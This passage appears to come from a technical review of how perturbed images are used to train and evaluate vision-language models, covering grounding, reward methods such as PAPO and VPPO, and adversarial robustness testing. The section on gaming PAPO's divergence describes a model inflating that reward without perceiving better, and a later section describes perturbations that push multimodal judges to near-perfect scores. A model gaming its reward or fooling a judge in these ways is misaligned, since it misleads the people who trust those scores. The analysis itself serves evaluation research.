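Despite the paper's title, pixel noise has the highest average on the other tests. But almost all of its lead over hidden-state noise comes from WeMath, where pixel noise raised accuracy from 49.1% to 64.3%. In the original NoisyRollout experiments, where a language model interpreted the answers, the WeMath scores were 67.4% for GRPO and 69.6% with noise. Most of the 15-point gain may therefore come from writing more answers in a form that the fixed rules can parse, rather than from better mathematics or vision.

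On POPE, hidden-state noise scored 87.0% at the lower setting, compared with 86.5% for pixel noise and 86.8% for plain GRPO. Hidden-state noise brought no average gain on the 3-billion-parameter model and a gain of 1.3 points on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Jerge and colleagues ran most configurations only once, so differences of a point are uncertain. They also didn't test whether a higher temperature for the first token alone would have the same effect. Still, if noise that barely changes the visual input gives a similar gain on most tests, part of NoisyRollout's benefit probably has little to do with visual perception.

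### Rewarding dependence on the image

When Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO, they attributed 67% to misreading the image. GRPO rewards a right answer however the model reaches it. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for answers that depend on the image:

J = J_GRPO + γ · KL( π(· | V, Q) ‖ π(· | V_mask, Q) )

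J is the quantity that training maximises. V_mask is the image with a random 60% of its patches blacked out, and γ sets the weight of the new term. This term is close to the grounding measure G of Ahmed and colleagues, but uses a masked image where G uses a different image. PAPO uses the masked image only to calculate how probable the existing answers would be with it, and doesn't generate new answers from it.

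Masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best. Random masking beat masking the most conspicuous patches, although careful selection had helped PEA-DPO. A completely black image gave a smaller gain, perhaps because the model can satisfy the term by reacting to whether a picture is present, regardless of what it shows.

PAPO raised the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 47.9% to 49.9% and that of Qwen3-VL-2B from 46.8% to 49.3%. The largest improvement Wang and colleagues report, 17.5%, is relative to a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that collapsed during training. That version used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that avoids groups with identical rewards and omits the penalty for departing from the reference model. Their additional experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model include fairer comparisons:

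| Training | Average score without PAPO's term | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| DAPO | 55.01 (collapsed) | not reported |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.27 | 63.16 |

Removing the reference penalty from GRPO alone achieved almost as much as PAPO. Penalising entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities are, raised DAPO's score by over seven points, and adding PAPO's term and its own entropy penalties raised it by less than one more. The 3-billion-parameter model provides better evidence for PAPO, which still gained three points there after Wang and colleagues removed the reference penalty from both GRPO and PAPO.

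PAPO and NoisyRollout also work together. On the 3-billion-parameter model, NoisyRollout alone scored 50.6%, PAPO alone 49.9% and the combination 51.9%.

### How a model can game the divergence

A model can increase the divergence without getting better at perceiving images. In the B-APO example, masking the photograph changed the probabilities of "fork", "knife" and all other answers from 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, a divergence of 0.55. If training changes only the masked case, to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the divergence rises to 3.5. The model's answers about the original photograph are unchanged, but it now gives absurd answers whenever patches are missing.

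The model can also write strange tokens for the original image that would be even less likely with the masked one. The reward for right answers counteracts this, but the divergence has no upper limit, so a large enough γ can overwhelm that reward. With γ = 0.04, the average score of the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 34.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at γ = 0.02, but the smaller one did not.

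Wang and colleagues found that the collapsed larger model began some answers sensibly and then filled them with unrelated words and numbers. The divergence varied across the tokens of an answer about 8.4 times as much as it did in a model trained with GRPO. During the collapse, the reward for right answers fell, more tokens reached the clipping limit, and entropy rose with both the original and the masked image. Masking the whole image sped up the collapse.

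The way PAPO estimates the divergence may contribute to the problem. Its formula is r − log r − 1, where r is the answer's probability with the original image divided by its probability with the masked one. The standard estimator for answers sampled with the original image uses the inverse ratio. A token that is 100 times as probable with the original image contributes 3.6 under the standard estimator but 94.4 under the printed formula. If the code follows the printed formula, a few extreme tokens can dominate the term.

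The remedy, called double entropy loss, penalises high entropy with both the original and the masked image. It prevented the collapse of the larger model at γ = 0.02 and gave the best score, 61.7%. Penalising entropy only with the original image also prevented the collapse (61.1%), as did a stronger reference penalty (60.4%). Penalising entropy only with the masked image just delayed it. At γ = 0.04, even the double penalty did not prevent collapse.

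The entropy penalty stops the model from producing random text, but it doesn't ensure that a larger divergence comes from reading the picture more accurately. In the example, the model puts 0.98 of its probability on other answers when patches are missing. If nearly all of that goes to one absurd answer, the entropy is very low, so the penalty is small.

### Choosing which tokens to train

An alternative is to use the divergence to decide where the model should learn. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, measure it at each token:

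S_t = KL( π(· | V, Q, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | V′, Q, earlier tokens) )

They found that most tokens in the model's reasoning hardly depend on the image. Those that do are often numbers and geometric terms, though words such as "since" and "therefore" can also score highly. Their method, VPPO, updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest S_t in each answer. It also multiplies the advantage of the whole answer by a factor that starts at 0.9 and grows with the average S_t. Because this factor strengthens both the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for a right one, VPPO, unlike PAPO, doesn't favour dependence on the image for its own sake.

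VPPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 55.0% with DAPO to 57.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 63.5% to 64.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. As a control, Huang and colleagues trained on a random 40% of tokens, which scored 54.8%, and on the 40% with the highest entropy, which scored 55.7%. Selecting tokens by S_t, without changing the advantages of whole answers, scored 57.1%. S_t therefore seems to identify tokens worth training on, and the gain doesn't come simply from training on fewer tokens.

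PGPO, which Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, replaces this cut-off with gradual weights. For each token, it measures the difference S_t between the model's predictions with and without the image, then rescales log(1 + S_t) within each answer to a value I_t between 0 and 1. The token's weight is I_t/0.4 if I_t is below 0.4, and 1 + 2(I_t − 0.4)/0.6 otherwise. Four tokens with values of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 therefore get weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3. PGPO then scales these to 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67, so that they average 1 and the answer keeps its total advantage. This changes only how credit is distributed among an answer's tokens, so an answer that barely uses the image still counts as much as one that relies on it.

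Ye and colleagues reran the competing methods on Qwen2.5-VL and report these average scores:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 43.84 | 52.69 |
| PAPO | 45.19 | 53.58 |
| VPPO | 45.31 | 54.08 |
| PGPO | 46.00 | 54.70 |

PGPO's headline gain of 18.7 points is over the 7-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning, and its gain over DAPO is about two points. DAPO hardly improved when given the same training time as PGPO. But PGPO is sensitive to its settings. Of the six combinations of threshold and boost that Ye and colleagues tried on the smaller model, two scored below DAPO on MathVerse, which also counts towards the averages in the table. PGPO's small lead over VPPO could partly come from the choice of settings.

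### Training an attacker alongside the model

*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed noise and masks with an attacker that learns. In its method, Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT), the attacker, Qwen-Image-Edit, edits images, and the defender is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, adding a canister to a scene makes an ordinary model misjudge where a phone is relative to a bottle.

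Before reinforcement learning, Bao and colleagues fine-tune the attacker on examples of misleading objects, because the original editor tended to insert the object the question was about. In each of three rounds, the attacker then edits photographs on which the defender originally answered correctly, and a version of GRPO for image generators rewards edits that cause mistakes. The updated attacker produces new training images, and Bao and colleagues keep those on which the defender answers correctly in three to seven of ten attempts. They then use DAPO to train the defender to answer correctly on these images.

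Like a stability pair, this training is sound only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Bao and colleagues draw a box around each object named in the question and compare its contents before and after the edit, using a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical patches. If any box scores below 0.3, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise it gets 0.2, or 1.0 if the defender then answers wrongly twice in a row.

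This check protects the named objects but not everything else an answer may depend on. If the question is how many forks are on the table, the attacker can add a fork outside the box without changing anything inside it. The initial fine-tuning data went through further checks against such duplicates, but the attacker's reward includes only the similarity score. The difficulty filter offers some protection, since a defender that detects two forks should rarely give the old answer. The risk is still real, because the attacker learned to remove and replace objects even though its first examples only added them.

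The results include a control trained on the unedited photographs:

| Training | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.01 | 64.12 | 64.88 | 77.12 |
| Unedited photographs | 74.79 | 71.75 | 70.62 | 79.75 |
| AOT, three rounds | 80.25 | 72.38 | 71.50 | 80.00 |

VStar and HRBench test perception of details in high-resolution images. On both versions of HRBench and on POPE, training on the unedited photographs accounts for about nine tenths of the gain. AOT adds much more on VStar, but the training photographs also come from the VStar project, so this test is the closest to the defender's training data.

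Training on the edited images also helps models other than the defender. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.99% on VStar before training, 81.93% after training on the unedited photographs and 86.55% after training on the third round of edits. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the corresponding scores were 51.26%, 53.78% and 55.88%. The attacker therefore seems to produce images that are difficult for several models, not just for the defender.

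## What a changed answer and a better score show about grounding

Some methods, such as image pairs and PAPO, reward a model for changing its answer when the image changes, while others, such as stability pairs and AOT, reward it for keeping its answer. A grounded model has to do both, depending on whether the alteration affects what the question is about.

### Two ways to fail

For the photograph of a plate and a fork and the question "What is on the table?", there are four possible outcomes:

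| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant content unchanged | Correct behaviour, if the answer was right | Too sensitive: "fork" becomes "knife" under invisible noise |
| Relevant content changed | Too invariant: still "fork" after an editor has put a knife there | Correct behaviour, if the new answer is right |

A model can do well in one row without grounding its answers in the image. A model that never uses the image is perfectly stable in the top row, and one that picked a random answer for every new set of pixels would nearly always change its answer in the bottom row, though seldom to the right one. Showing grounding therefore requires testing both rows and checking that the answers are correct.

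An answer that flips under invisible noise belongs in the top right cell. The flip shows that the answer depends on the pixels, since a model that ignored the picture would have given the same answer with or without the noise. But the noise left the content unchanged, so the answer depends on the pixels in a way that doesn't follow the content. The flip doesn't show whether the original "fork" came from the shape of the fork, from some faint texture or partly from the language prior.

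### A blind model that wins under attack

Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark of yes/no questions, and 70% of the answers can be guessed from the text. One model uses the images and the other doesn't. The benchmark's designers then edit each photograph to reverse the correct answer, and the model that uses the images is as accurate on the edited photographs as on the originals.

| Model | Original images | Attacked images | Right on both the original and the edit |
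|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Looks at the image | 85% | 40% | At least 70% |

On robust accuracy alone, the blind model scores 30 points higher. It would still score higher at any larger perturbation budget, because changing the pixels can't affect its answers. The ranking reverses on the edited pairs, because the blind model gives the same answer to both versions and so always gets one wrong. The looking model gets 15% of each version wrong, so it can fail on at most 30% of the pairs.

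Training could therefore raise robust accuracy by making a model use the image less. If the looking model answered a random half of the questions from the text alone, it would score 77.5% on the original images and 55% under attack. Its robust accuracy would rise by 15 points, even though it would resist attacks no better when it did use the image. A clean score that moves towards the score without images is a sign of this problem. AdPO's clean scores hardly fell, so this can't explain much of its gain. It more plausibly explains part of TeCoA's gain, because TeCoA lowered LLaVA's clean scores much more.

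### The tradeoff between invariance and sensitivity

Researchers have studied both kinds of failure in image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change to an image "semantic" if it changes the label a person would give, and "nuisance" if it doesn't. A classifier is too sensitive if a nuisance change alters its decision, and too invariant if a semantic change doesn't.

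Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can also run in reverse, to show how much an image can change without changing a classifier's output. Its error rate of 29.5% was close to that of standard networks such as VGG19 (28.7%). The network turns a photograph into 1,000 class scores and a much larger set of numbers that it doesn't use for classification. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based search found similar pictures for ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

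They trace this partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for using enough features to predict the label but not for using the rest. DPO has a similar problem, because a model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates the chosen example from the rejected one.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied how training a classifier to be robust within a fixed budget of pixel changes affects its invariance. For example, some altered images of a handwritten 3 still show a 3 but are further from the original, in pixel terms, than the nearest image that shows a 5. If the budget is too small to reach the 5, the classifier may still fail on the more distant 3s. If the budget is large enough to reach the 5, training requires the classifier to label that 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues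 prove that constructing a distance measure without this problem is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

They tested a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand to make them look like other digits, and people labelled the results. The classifier agreed with the people on 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. On the automatic examples, it still gave the original label 96% of the time. The proof was correct, but the changes had often made the original label wrong.

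Robust training made this failure worse. On automatically generated examples that changed people's labels at a budget of 0.3, an undefended classifier agreed with people 33% of the time, while one adversarially trained at that budget never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such examples than undefended ones. Adding small rotations and shifts to training reduced the problem, but classifiers trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

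A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, far above the 2/255 and 4/255 used to train FARE and AdPO. Changes within those smaller budgets won't turn a clearly visible fork into a knife, so the tradeoff doesn't show that these encoders are too invariant. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on larger changes that altered the digit. They also cite a case in which a change of 16/255, the largest budget in AdPO's tests, made a cat look like a shower curtain. The experiments on FARE and AdPO described above don't test LLaVA with robust encoders on photographs in which an editor has changed the relevant object, and such a test would be worth running.

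### Noise that lowers the hallucination score

Invisible noise can also make answers better. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison as Cure*, leave the model frozen and optimise a perturbation for each image when a user asks a question. They call the method visual adversarial perturbation (VAP). It needs no correct answer. The model answers the question about the perturbed image, describes that image without a question, and describes a very noisy copy. CLIP's text encoder measures how similar these texts are, and the perturbation aims to

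- make the answer more similar to the model's own description of the perturbed image,
- make the answer less similar to the description of the noisy copy, and
- make the two descriptions less similar to each other.

VAP estimates the gradient by trying random changes to the image and comparing the results, so it doesn't need access to the model's parameters. The stated perturbation budget is 2, apparently in units of 1/255.

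On POPE, VAP improved all eight models on all three sets of questions. On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 79.80% to 80.97% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 82.00% to 84.81% for Intern-VL2, the largest gain. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower with Gaussian noise of the same strength than with VAP, so the direction of the perturbation matters. VAP had a smaller effect on captions. When LLaVA-1.5 wrote short captions for 1,000 photographs, the share containing invented objects fell from 6.6% to 6.5%, a difference of one caption.

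A better POPE score can come from a shift towards answering "yes" or "no". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, showed this for visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts a model's scores on a noisy image from its scores on the original. P²-DPO uses the same subtraction to write its chosen answers. On one part of POPE, where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" too rarely, contrastive decoding raised its share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the method raised that share from 54.0% to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those from contrastive decoding.

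VAP doesn't follow this pattern. The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so a model's share of "yes" answers equals half its recall divided by its precision. On the hardest set, the share calculated this way rose from 60.9% to 61.1% with VAP for LLaVA-1.5, and from 38.7% to 39.0% for Intern-VL2. Precision and recall both rose, so a general shift towards one answer can't explain the gains.

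The gains may have other explanations. Zhang and colleagues used different loss weights and noise levels for different models, and they report no error bars. When they changed one weight at a time on Intern-VL2, accuracy ranged from 86.7% to 88.1%. That range is about as large as many of the gains, so choosing settings on the test questions would inflate the results. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the settings. Unless some of Intern-VL2's answers were neither "yes" nor "no", its precision and recall also imply an accuracy of 82.9% before VAP instead of 82.0%, which would cut its gain to about 1.8 points.

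BEAF is the better test of grounding. It compares a model's answers about an object before and after the object is removed from a photograph. LLaVA-1.5 answered both questions correctly for 34.25% of the removed objects without VAP and 34.83% with it. VAP hardly changed LLaVA's main failure, which was to keep answering "yes" after the removal. This happened in 60.74% of cases without VAP and 60.72% with it. Intern-VL2 did somewhat better, answering both questions correctly in 64.12% of cases without VAP and 66.15% with it.

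A changed answer belongs in the top right cell of the two-by-two table even when the change is a correction. If invisible noise corrects an answer about a chair, the model gives different answers to two pictures with the same content. VAP may move the model to the better answer, which is useful, but it doesn't remove the instability. Its objective also rewards agreement with the model's own description, so if that description includes a chair that isn't in the picture, VAP may reinforce the mistake.

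### Testing without the image

Removing the image shows how much of a benchmark score a model could get from the text. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, the wording of the instructions made a large difference. GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Tests that use the usual instruction to guess can therefore underestimate how much of the score a model could get from the text.

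The proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. But the filter also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on 49% of the questions. On MicroVQA, whose questions have five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores after filtering are low partly because the filter keeps questions that the models tend to get wrong.

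Repeated attempts help to distinguish lucky guesses from answers that the text gives away. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that one model scored 53.6% with images and 6.6% without them on 522 visual reasoning tasks. Without images, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four in all three. One lucky pass was on a question with only two possible answers, whether a seated musician could touch the conductor or the conductor was too far away. The model chose "too far away". *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, adds the reverse check, which removes the question but keeps the image and any answer options. This can reveal options that give the answer away.

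In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote four new questions for each of 540 images, with different amounts of help from the original question. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them. Asadi and colleagues found a much smaller drop for frontier models on other benchmarks, so the result of a no-image test depends heavily on the questions and the models.

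A large drop in score without the image doesn't show which part of the image a model uses. The models in *CounterCount* that apparently recalled a parrot's usual number of legs would do badly without the image, but they weren't counting. Scoring a refusal to answer without an image as an error also exaggerates the drop. A training method can increase the drop by making answers without images worse, so the score with images has to rise as well.

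### Edited images, attention and divergence

Swapping in an unrelated photograph has the same limitation as removing the image, because it changes the subject along with the detail. Editing one detail is more informative. ViLP and *CounterCount* use images that contradict the expected answer, but a model could do well on such images by distrusting common sense. B-APO's VLind-Bench scores don't rule this out. The test therefore has to require a correct answer about the ordinary version too. Image editors also leave traces, so a fair test needs a second edit of similar size that doesn't affect the answer.

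Attention maps show where a model draws information from, but its answer may not follow from that information. P²-DPO's response pairs target this failure. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B. From the eighth layer onwards, a linear classifier could detect from the model's internal vectors whether an object was in the image, even though the model still gave some wrong answers. Written reasoning is no more reliable as evidence of grounding, since the models that Asadi and colleagues tested described images in convincing detail when they had been given none.

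Divergence measures, such as PAPO's added term, show that the image affects the model's output, but a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean better grounding. Bendre and colleagues took POPE questions to which the model had answered "yes" and measured how adding noise to the image changed the log-odds of that answer. If noise mainly removed support for correct answers, this change should distinguish them from hallucinations. It ranked a randomly chosen hallucination and a randomly chosen correct answer in the expected order 52.3% of the time, and the confidence interval included the 50% expected by chance.

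This result concerns one model and the balance between "yes" and "no", so it doesn't rule out every divergence measure. But it weakens the assumption that answers come from the language prior if they don't change when noise is added to the image. It also casts doubt on P²-DPO's chosen answers, because boosting the words that noise makes less likely may not favour the words that the image supports.

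### Judges that noise can mislead

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to grade answers and images, and these judges have the same weakness as the models they grade. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) optimised image changes of at most 8/255 to raise the scores of several judges. When LLaVA-1.5-7B judged how well images matched their descriptions by the probability of answering "yes", the average score rose from 63.0 to 98.6 out of 100. With Gaussian noise, it was 62.5. The effect of the attack depended heavily on the scoring method. With one prompt for a written rating, the attack raised the same model's average only from 89.2 to 89.9.

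This matters for preference data if a judge sees the perturbed image. A perturbation that makes one model see a knife may also make a judge built on that model see one and approve "knife" as correct. The judge should see the original image, or compare the answer with a human annotation, as GPT-4 does in MMHal-Bench.

### The best reply for the training methods

A defender of these methods can accept all of this and reply that the perturbations are a way to produce training data, not a test of grounding, so they should be judged by what the data train the model to do. *OViP* (2025), which trains on both response pairs and image pairs, makes the central argument that if the question and answer stay fixed, the model can learn the preference only from the visual input. Developers also know about the text shortcut, which Liu and colleagues cite as a reason for adding AdPO's second loss.

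There is also evidence that training can improve the use of images. Image-DPO modestly raised accuracy on ViLP's contradicting pictures, and MBPO made chosen answers depend more on the image. Singla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and report gains on all four versions of their questions, which carried over to new images. Open models could answer few of these questions from the text alone, so better guessing is unlikely to explain the gains. But people had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers to the hardest version, so automatically written questions of this kind need careful checking before anyone trains on them.

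The reply is convincing about text shortcuts but doesn't address visual ones. "Only from the visual input" includes blur, editing traces and the picture's style as well as the fork. The training objective gives a reason to expect better grounding, but whether a particular model has achieved it has to be tested separately.

### Tests that would support a grounding claim

A suitable test would use three versions of each photograph: the original, an edit that changes the right answer, and an edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture that leaves the answer alone. Suppose that the original shows the usual thing, such as a plate with a fork, and that the relevant edit replaces the fork with something unusual. Different strategies then produce different results:

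| How the model answers | Original | Irrelevant edit | Relevant edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual answer | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Rejects the usual answer | Wrong | Wrong | Right at best |
| Changes its answer if the image looks edited | Right | Wrong | Right at best |
| Reads the relevant detail | Right | Right | Right |

The score would be the share of photographs for which the model gets all three versions right, measured before and after training. Running the model several times without images would show whether its usual answer comes from the question or from recognising the subject. For yes/no questions, the share of "yes" answers should accompany the score.

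Researchers would also need a control model, trained on the same questions with ordinary wrong answers, to show that the perturbations caused an improvement. Huang and colleagues used such a control for VisualDeltas, and it achieved most of the gain without any altered images. None of the training experiments described here combines this kind of control with all three versions of the photographs.

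Results on optimised perturbations should be reported separately. A model can ground its answers in ordinary images, identifying forks and knives correctly in nearly every photograph people take, and still fail when an attacker searches for the worst possible change. The looking model that scored 85% and 40% is an example.

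## What the results show about robustness

Papers call a vision-language model "robust" on three kinds of evidence: it handles ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, it withstands one fixed attack, or it withstands an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence to get around it. Most preference methods built on perturbed images have only the first kind of evidence or none.

### Corruptions, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

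A corruption test samples damage at random, so it estimates a model's average performance and reveals little about the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an optimiser searching for one would have a much better chance.

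Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to corruptions either. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured how far LLaVA's caption scores on COCO fell between the mildest and harshest levels of 15 ordinary corruptions. The score fell further with the attack-resistant FARE encoder than with plain CLIP for 13 of the 15, though not for JPEG compression. For fog, the drop was 84% with FARE and 14% with CLIP. For Gaussian noise, it was 56% with FARE and 34% with CLIP.

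In the same study, measured robustness depended heavily on whether the attack was designed for the model being tested. LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored about 117 on unattacked COCO images. It still scored 114.1 on images perturbed at 8/255 to mislead LLaVA with plain CLIP, but only 19.1 on images perturbed at the same budget to mislead the FARE model itself. Testing FARE only on stored images made for CLIP would therefore make it seem almost unaffected by attacks.

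A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but an attack may fail because it is poorly designed rather than because the model is robust. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack within the same budget.

### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the encoder, a tiny change to a value nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to decide which way to move each value, so it fails to find an attack, and accuracy under attack looks almost as high as accuracy on clean images. But the model may be no safer, because an attacker can still change the rounded values. For example, raising a value by 4, from 102 to 106, raises the rounded value by 16, from 96 to 112.

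Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can make gradients useless, and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step such as rounding that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the defence normally but treats that step as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.
- Some defences change the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
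- Some defences pass the image through a long chain of computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the chain leaves the image unchanged.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers claimed resistance to attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to attackers. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that didn't rely on this, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its range.

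Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed, allowing larger perturbations doesn't help the attacker, and even an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails on some images.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can be unsound without showing any of these signs, because the signs don't cover every case. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. The paper focuses on defences that inject random noise, which often seem strong mostly because their gradients are useless.

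Even designers who test their own defences with adaptive attacks often stop too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose papers already included such attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

An attack can also fail because it was too short or aimed at too narrow a goal. Malik and colleagues first attacked LLaVA with 100 steps of APGD, trying to make one reference answer less likely. At 8/255, plain CLIP, which has no defence, still scored 26.3% on VQAv2, which would look like partial robustness. They then switched to a multi-stage attack modelled on that of Schlarmann and colleagues, which targets several reference answers, and the score dropped to zero. For FARE, the average caption score was 39.0 under the first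 attack and 13.0 under the second.

### A checklist for attack tests

Most of the following items come from Carlini and colleagues. The last is ordinary statistics.

| Item | What a good test does |
|---|---|
| Budget and norm | States the largest change allowed and how it measures change, then raises the budget until the attack always succeeds |
| Knowledge | Assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works |
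| Whole model | Attacks everything between the pixels and the answer, including any processing of the image |
| Steps | Doubles the number of steps and confirms that the attack doesn't succeed more often |
| Restarts | Repeats the search from about ten random starting points, at least once, to see whether the result changes |
| Variety | Uses attacks other than the one in training, including one without gradients |
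| Randomness | Averages over many random draws if the defence is random |
| Sample size | Tests enough images for the difference it reports |

The norm matters because training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

Malik and colleagues illustrate why the attack should cover the whole model. LLaVA with AdvXL-G, a large robust encoder, scored 75.6 on COCO captions under attack at 8/255. When they added plain CLIP as a second encoder, the score fell to 10.9, because the attacker could mislead the model through CLIP alone. Testing only the robust encoder would have missed this weakness.

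Results from several attacks should be combined image by image. Suppose one attack makes the model fail on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another makes it fail on images 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image leaves only 10%.

An accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on 500 images and about 10 points on 100 images. Testing two models on the same images can measure the difference between them more precisely, but a lead of one or two points on a single dataset is weak evidence.

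Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item. Still, a paper that fails several items gives readers little reason to believe the robust accuracy it reports.

### Encoders trained against attacks from the start

TeCoA, FARE and AdPO all fine-tune CLIP's encoder and then put it into a vision-language model that expects CLIP's features. Malik and colleagues argue that this need for compatibility limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead built LLaVA around encoders that other researchers had trained against attacks from the start. They used LLaVA's standard two stages of training, first for the connector alone and then for the connector and language model together. They call this end-to-end training, although the encoder stays frozen by default.

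To choose encoders with little compute, researchers fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and tested how well the mapped features could classify attacked images using text. Large encoders trained on image–text pairs did well, while those trained only on ImageNet's class labels did poorly. The one ImageNet-only encoder they then put into LLaVA did poorly there too.

The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. The attack is the stronger, multi-stage one at 8/255.

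| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP, a method similar to FARE | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| Trained against attacks on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained against attacks on web image–text pairs | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
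| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and it also did better on clean images. It is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so size doesn't explain the gap. Under attack, the model still lost more than half of its caption score and half of its accuracy on questions.

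Whether compatibility with CLIP holds FARE back is less clear. Retraining LLaVA around the encoder doesn't seem to be enough by itself. When Malik and colleagues retrained the whole language model around each encoder, FARE scored 18.0 on COCO under the strong attack, compared with 47.1 for AdvXL-G. But the better encoders also had far more adversarial training, on web-scale data, whereas FARE had two passes over ImageNet. The amount of training, the type of data and the freedom to depart from CLIP all changed together.

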